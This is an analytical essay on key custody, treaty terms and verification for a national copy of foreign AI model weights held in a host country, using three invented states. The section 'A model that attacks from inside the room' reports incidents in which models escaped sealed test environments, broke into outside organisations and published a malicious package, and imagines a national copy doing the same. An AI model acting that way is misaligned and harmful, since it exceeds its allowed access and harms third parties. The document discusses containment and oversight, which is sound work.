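A state that keeps a foreign company's model in another country has to settle who holds the decryption key. Estonia didn't face this question with its registers because nobody else had a claim to them. No published treaty appears to cover a national copy of model weights, so this example uses three invented countries. The comparison and assessment of the designs are original analysis, though one design resembles a published proposal.

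Galdia, the guest state, is a small country with a hostile neighbour. Its ministries use a model over the internet from a company in Sorvia, the supplier state. Galdia also rents a room in Hestria, the host state, under a treaty worded like the 2017 agreement. The room contains Galdia's own AI servers and an encrypted copy of the weights, which runs every day on a few sensitive tasks so that it is ready for a crisis. The servers need the key each time they start. Assume that the company does whatever Sorvia's government orders. The designs differ only in who has the key:

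- **Guest-held key:** Galdia has the only key and Hestria just shelters the room, as Luxembourg presumably does for Estonia.
- **Supplier-held key:** The company keeps the key in Sorvia and lends it to the servers for a week at a time.
- **Split key:** Galdia, Sorvia and Hestria have one share each, and any two of them can open the copy.

The Tony Blair Institute lists cryptographic controls among the functions a government should not delegate to a host or provider, which would rule out every option except the guest-held key. That advice is sound for a state's own records, but the company in Sorvia owns these weights and would be harmed if they were stolen, so it has good reason to want the key too.

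### How two shares out of three open the copy

The split key relies on secret sharing, which Estonia could also use for its registers. Real systems use a kind of clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. Take a clock that runs from 0 to 10, and let the key be 5. Whoever sets up the system picks a secret step, here 3, and adds it once for Galdia's share, twice for Sorvia's and three times for Hestria's:

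- Galdia: 5 + 3 = 8.
- Sorvia: 8 + 3 = 11, which is 0 on this clock.
- Hestria: 0 + 3 = 3.

If Galdia and Sorvia compare shares, they find that moving from 8 to 0 takes 3 places, so the step is 3. Counting back one step from Galdia's 8 gives the key, 5. Galdia and Hestria are two steps apart, and moving from 8 to 3 takes 6 places, so they also find a step of 3 and a key of 5. Sorvia and Hestria can recover the key the same way.

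Galdia's 8 on its own fits every possible key, such as 5 with a step of 3 or 6 with a step of 2, so even a faster computer could not find the right one.

Once two parties have combined their shares, anyone who sees the complete key can keep it and use it again without permission. The servers should therefore combine the shares inside protected hardware and erase the key when they shut down.

### Four events

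| Event | Guest-held key | Supplier-held key | Split key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorvia cuts access | Runs on, without updates | Stops within a week | Runs on if Hestria helps |
| Sorvia presses Hestria | Runs unless Hestria openly breaks the treaty | Sorvia can stop it without Hestria | Stops at the next restart if Hestria withholds its share |
| Hestria cuts power or bars entry | Stops at once, or when something needs repair; Galdia can start a spare copy alone | Stops in the same way; a spare copy needs Sorvia | Stops in the same way; a spare copy needs Sorvia |
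| Galdia is occupied | Serves whoever has the key and can reach the servers | Serves the government that Sorvia chooses | Sorvia and Hestria can restart it for the government in exile |

Suppose Sorvia orders the company to cut Galdia off, as the United States did to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. With a guest-held key, Galdia may face a lawsuit in Hestria if its licence ends, but nobody in Sorvia can switch the model off. If the supplier holds the key, the servers stop when the week runs out, so the copy gives Galdia at most a week longer than the online service. That copy would still be useful if a missile hit the company's data centre but not its key server.

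The split key is weakest when another country puts pressure on Hestria. Sorvia might threaten to stop selling AI chips to Hestria unless it shuts the copy down. If Galdia holds the whole key, Hestria must cut the power or turn away Galdia's engineers, either of which is an obvious breach of the treaty. If the key is split, Hestria can simply withhold its share. For example, when the servers restart after a routine update, Galdia sends its share and Hestria delays its own for a "legal review". The treaty could require Hestria to respond within 24 hours, but it would be better to give that share to a fourth country, so that Hestria doesn't have a less obvious way to stop the model than cutting the power.

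A split key also lets Sorvia and Hestria open the copy without Galdia. They would gain little from the original weights, which the company already has. But they could read any version that Galdia's officials had trained further on confidential files, so Galdia should encrypt its own additions with a separate key.

If Hestria cuts the power, no key arrangement helps, and the designs differ only in what Galdia can do with a spare copy elsewhere. Galdia would also need machines to run that copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls possession of weights "necessary but not sufficient". It gives the example of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, or eight servers of the usual kind, which would draw about 80 kilowatts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would need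 tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for the infrastructure to run such models for sensitive work. Galdia may not be able to afford a second set of servers, though it can easily afford the disks to store a second copy.

The split key works best if Galdia is occupied. An invader who captures Galdia's share can't open the copy with that share alone, and Sorvia and Hestria can restart the model for the exiled government even if Galdia's share is lost. A guest-held key requires Galdia to have moved it somewhere safe abroad before the invasion. A supplier-held key also keeps the model from the invader, but the exiled government depends on Sorvia's foreign policy for access.

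Galdia should therefore hold the key itself if the model is open or if the company agrees. For a powerful closed model, it will probably have to accept a split key, and should insist that the third share goes to someone other than the host. The commentator Leicht argues in *import imperatives* that a state can't stockpile AI capability and can never fully escape the risk of a cut-off. A national copy is a partial exception because it preserves one level of capability, even as newer models overtake it. Keeping such a copy is compatible with Leicht's own recommendation of high-security data centres for national security work, under contracts with developers.

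### Published proposals for sharing weights

The closest published proposal to the split key is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It proposes that the United States and eight other founding countries jointly develop AI able to do essentially all economically useful work. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding country a part, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The founders' leaders would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and says many details are probably wrong.

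That plan is meant mainly to stop the United States from seizing a jointly owned model. Galdia worries instead that others will stop it from using a model it needs. A high threshold and shared shutdown switches make seizure harder, but they also make it easier for a few governments to deny the model to everyone else.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something closer to a national copy. A US-led partnership of allies would train a model on shared computers. The partnership could then transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country, which would give local users access. The allies would first need sufficiently secure systems. The paper compares the transfer to moving uranium under international supervision.

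*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with an extra processor that enforces agreed rules. Sorvia could send the model to Galdia's chips with no way to take it back, and Galdia could use it privately but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. Galdia would then have the independence of a guest-held key, and the company would keep the weights secret. But the full design is still a proposal, and Galdia needs a fallback it can use now.

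The weights could also be held in escrow, where a third party keeps assets for both sides and releases them on agreed conditions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers escrow as a way for the United States to show that it will keep its promises on AI. One difficulty is that a country with powerful AI might steal the assets back. Sorvia would not need to steal its own weights, but it might want to destroy Galdia's copy, so a custodian should keep the weights in more than one place.

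### Who could enter the room to inspect it

Sorvia might refuse to release the weights unless it can check that Galdia isn't copying them or using them to attack other countries. Nobody asked for such checks on Estonia's land register, and the 2017 agreement has no procedure for them.

Article 3 forbids officials "of Luxembourg" from entering without Estonia's approval. The ban does not expressly cover inspectors from the European Commission or an international agency, but they would still need legal authority from elsewhere to enter, and Luxembourg would have to let them into the building. Luxembourg must also protect the room against "any intrusion", which could include an uninvited inspection.

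The Euratom Treaty gives European Commission inspectors access at all times to places where people handle civil nuclear material. There appears to be no equivalent for a state's AI servers. If the EU created one and Estonia refused entry, the inspectors would probably need Luxembourg's police to get in, and Article 3 names the police among those who may not enter without Estonia's consent. The United Nations Security Council could go further, because its binding decisions override other treaties, but any of its five permanent members could veto an inspection.

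The simplest lawful route is for Estonia to invite people in. It may admit anyone it likes, including a foreign inspector or a developer's engineer, without amending the agreement. But it can also refuse when an inspection matters most.

### A model that attacks from inside the room

In 2026 Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed and had broken into outside organisations (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*, 2026). By September it had disclosed four such incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

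Suppose Galdia's engineers make the same mistake in Hestria. They set the national copy to look for weaknesses in a replica of the tax system, accidentally leave a connection open and go home. At 3 a.m. the model publishes a malicious package and a hospital in Hestria installs it, but nobody in Galdia answers the phone.

Hestria could enter under the exception for "fire or other emergencies" that could endanger safety. A failing hospital endangers safety, and the clause does not require the danger to be inside the building. Galdia could reply that "other emergencies" means events that, like a fire, people have to enter the room to deal with. Hestria's case would be much weaker if the package had only stolen passwords from a software company.

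Hestria also doesn't need to enter the room, because it can disconnect the network cable outside. But Article 6 of the agreement forbids "any restriction of any kind" on the room's communications and makes no exception for emergencies. The treaty may therefore allow Hestria to enter the room but not to disconnect the cable, which is less intrusive. Hestria could invoke the general rule that a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, though a government lawyer would have to make that argument at short notice.

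If Hestria's technicians entered, they could probably switch off the servers, since that is the protective measure they went in to take. They still could not read the logs to find out what else the model had attacked, because the logs are inviolable archives. Galdia would have to investigate from abroad, which Yeong considers difficult, and other victims might need a warning in the meantime.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that models "go rogue" in such incidents. Discussing a similar case at OpenAI in July 2026, they argue that the phrase shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They recommend containing models with limited passwords and permissions, separate networks, and monitoring that detects a runaway process. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey place more emphasis on how developers train and test their models, which a country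 that only receives a model can't influence. Both points are right, but Galdia can promise only containment in a treaty, because it did not train the model.

### Checking the copy without searching the room

Galdia could agree in advance to regular inspections, which states have accepted at nuclear sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency as a mass of compromises that are mostly reliable, even though inspectors can't go wherever they like. In Hestria, inspectors might count the servers and read the record of which software ran, but not see what officials had asked the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers a similar arrangement for AI treaties, in which a third party reports only its main findings. It concludes that finding an inspector all the major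 powers would trust is extremely difficult. Galdia's task is easier because only three governments have to agree on one.

Tamper-evident seals would show inspectors whether anyone had opened a server since their last visit. They work less well for weights than for uranium, because a thief can copy weights without removing the original, and the copy may be on another continent by the time an inspector finds the broken seal. Inspectors in Hestria would also have to check every server rather than a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in a thousand of their proposed chips after manufacture, which would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. A single compromised chip would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being tested, and they note that one may be enough to extract a model.

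Remote proof would let Sorvia check the software every day, because the hardware that releases a key only to approved software can also send Sorvia that software's digital fingerprint. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that current hardware can protect weights, and describes ways to stop someone from cloning a protected program onto another machine. Aarne and Petrie are more doubtful about commercial designs, because chip companies rush products to market and usually plan for attackers weaker than a state. Their caution is more persuasive here, because Sorvia must also guard against Galdia's engineers, who can open the machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes special hardware modules for holding weights, which could eventually provide stronger evidence for an international agreement.

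Even perfect proof of which program is running does not reveal the purpose of the questions people send it. Sorvia could require a program that refuses to help with cyberattacks. But Galdia would then need Sorvia's approval for every software change, which would give Sorvia another way to cut Galdia off.

A limit on outgoing data would slow theft without exposing anyone's questions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) places weights in isolated networks that run only authorised software and cap outgoing traffic. A cap of 10 kilobytes a second would allow more than 1,500 words of English a second, enough for a few dozen officials to receive answers at once. Sending out a 500-gigabyte model at that rate would take about 19 months. The cap would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and it would not have stopped the malicious package, which could be very small.

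The safest option is to store the weights without any computers that can run them. The model then can't attack anyone from the room. Hestria supplies the electricity, so it can check for such computers without going in. Large AI servers would show up on the meter because they use much more power than a few storage servers. The meter could miss a small model running on a single chip, but anyone can download a model of that size.

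The drawback of this safety is that Galdia would have to find chips at short notice in a crisis. To prepare, it could reserve capacity in a commercial data centre and rehearse the move every year. Sorvia would probably accept no more than this arrangement in peacetime for a model that is good at breaking into networks. An open model needs none of these checks on possession, though Galdia should still contain it.

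### What a weights treaty would change

The following changes to the 2017 text are original suggestions. They assume that Galdia wants to run the model as well as store it.

| Clause of the 2017 agreement | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1, equipment | Include rented machines and machines that process data | AI chips mainly calculate, and Galdia may have to lease them |
| Articles 1 and 6, data | Name model weights as archives, whoever owns or installs them | The company could argue that borrowed weights are not Galdia's data |
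| Article 2, working condition | Specify power, cooling and maximum downtime | A stored register survives a power cut, but a running model stops |
| Article 3, entry | Oblige the host to keep out officials of all states and organisations, except agreed inspectors | The present ban names only the host's officials, and Galdia can refuse any inspection |
| Article 3, emergencies | If the model attacks outside systems, let the host disconnect it for up to 72 hours, and enter only if that fails | The milder measure should come first, and a time limit makes it harder to abuse |
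| Article 4, protection | Set a security standard for weights | The host's standard for its own data may be too low |
| Article 5, immunity | Block court orders to stop using the model for an agreed period after the licence ends | Galdia needs time to replace it |
| Article 6, communications | Allow an agreed cap on outgoing data | The present text forbids the host to restrict communications |
| Article 7, misuse | List permitted uses, and require containment and prompt reports of incidents | "Incompatible" use is too vague for a model that can act by accident |
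| Article 8, disputes | Appoint an arbitrator in advance who can give interim orders within days | Ordinary arbitration could outlast the crisis |
| Article 10, representative | Name successors abroad and a test for choosing between rival governments | Someone must be able to use Galdia's share of the key during an occupation |
| New clause on keys | Name the holders and set deadlines for releasing their shares | Silence would then count as a breach |
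| New clause for the supplier state | Promise notice before a cut-off, and allow Galdia to keep the copy and move it to a second host | Hestria can't waive Sorvia's laws |

Galdia and Hestria could agree on most of these by themselves, but the last requires Sorvia's signature and would be the hardest to get. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. In February 2026 Chavez found, in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, that the White House's technology office had not guaranteed partners uninterrupted access to the most advanced American AI. By October the United States had a new framework for controlling AI models but had not published it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it is not known whether the framework forbids sharing models with other governments.
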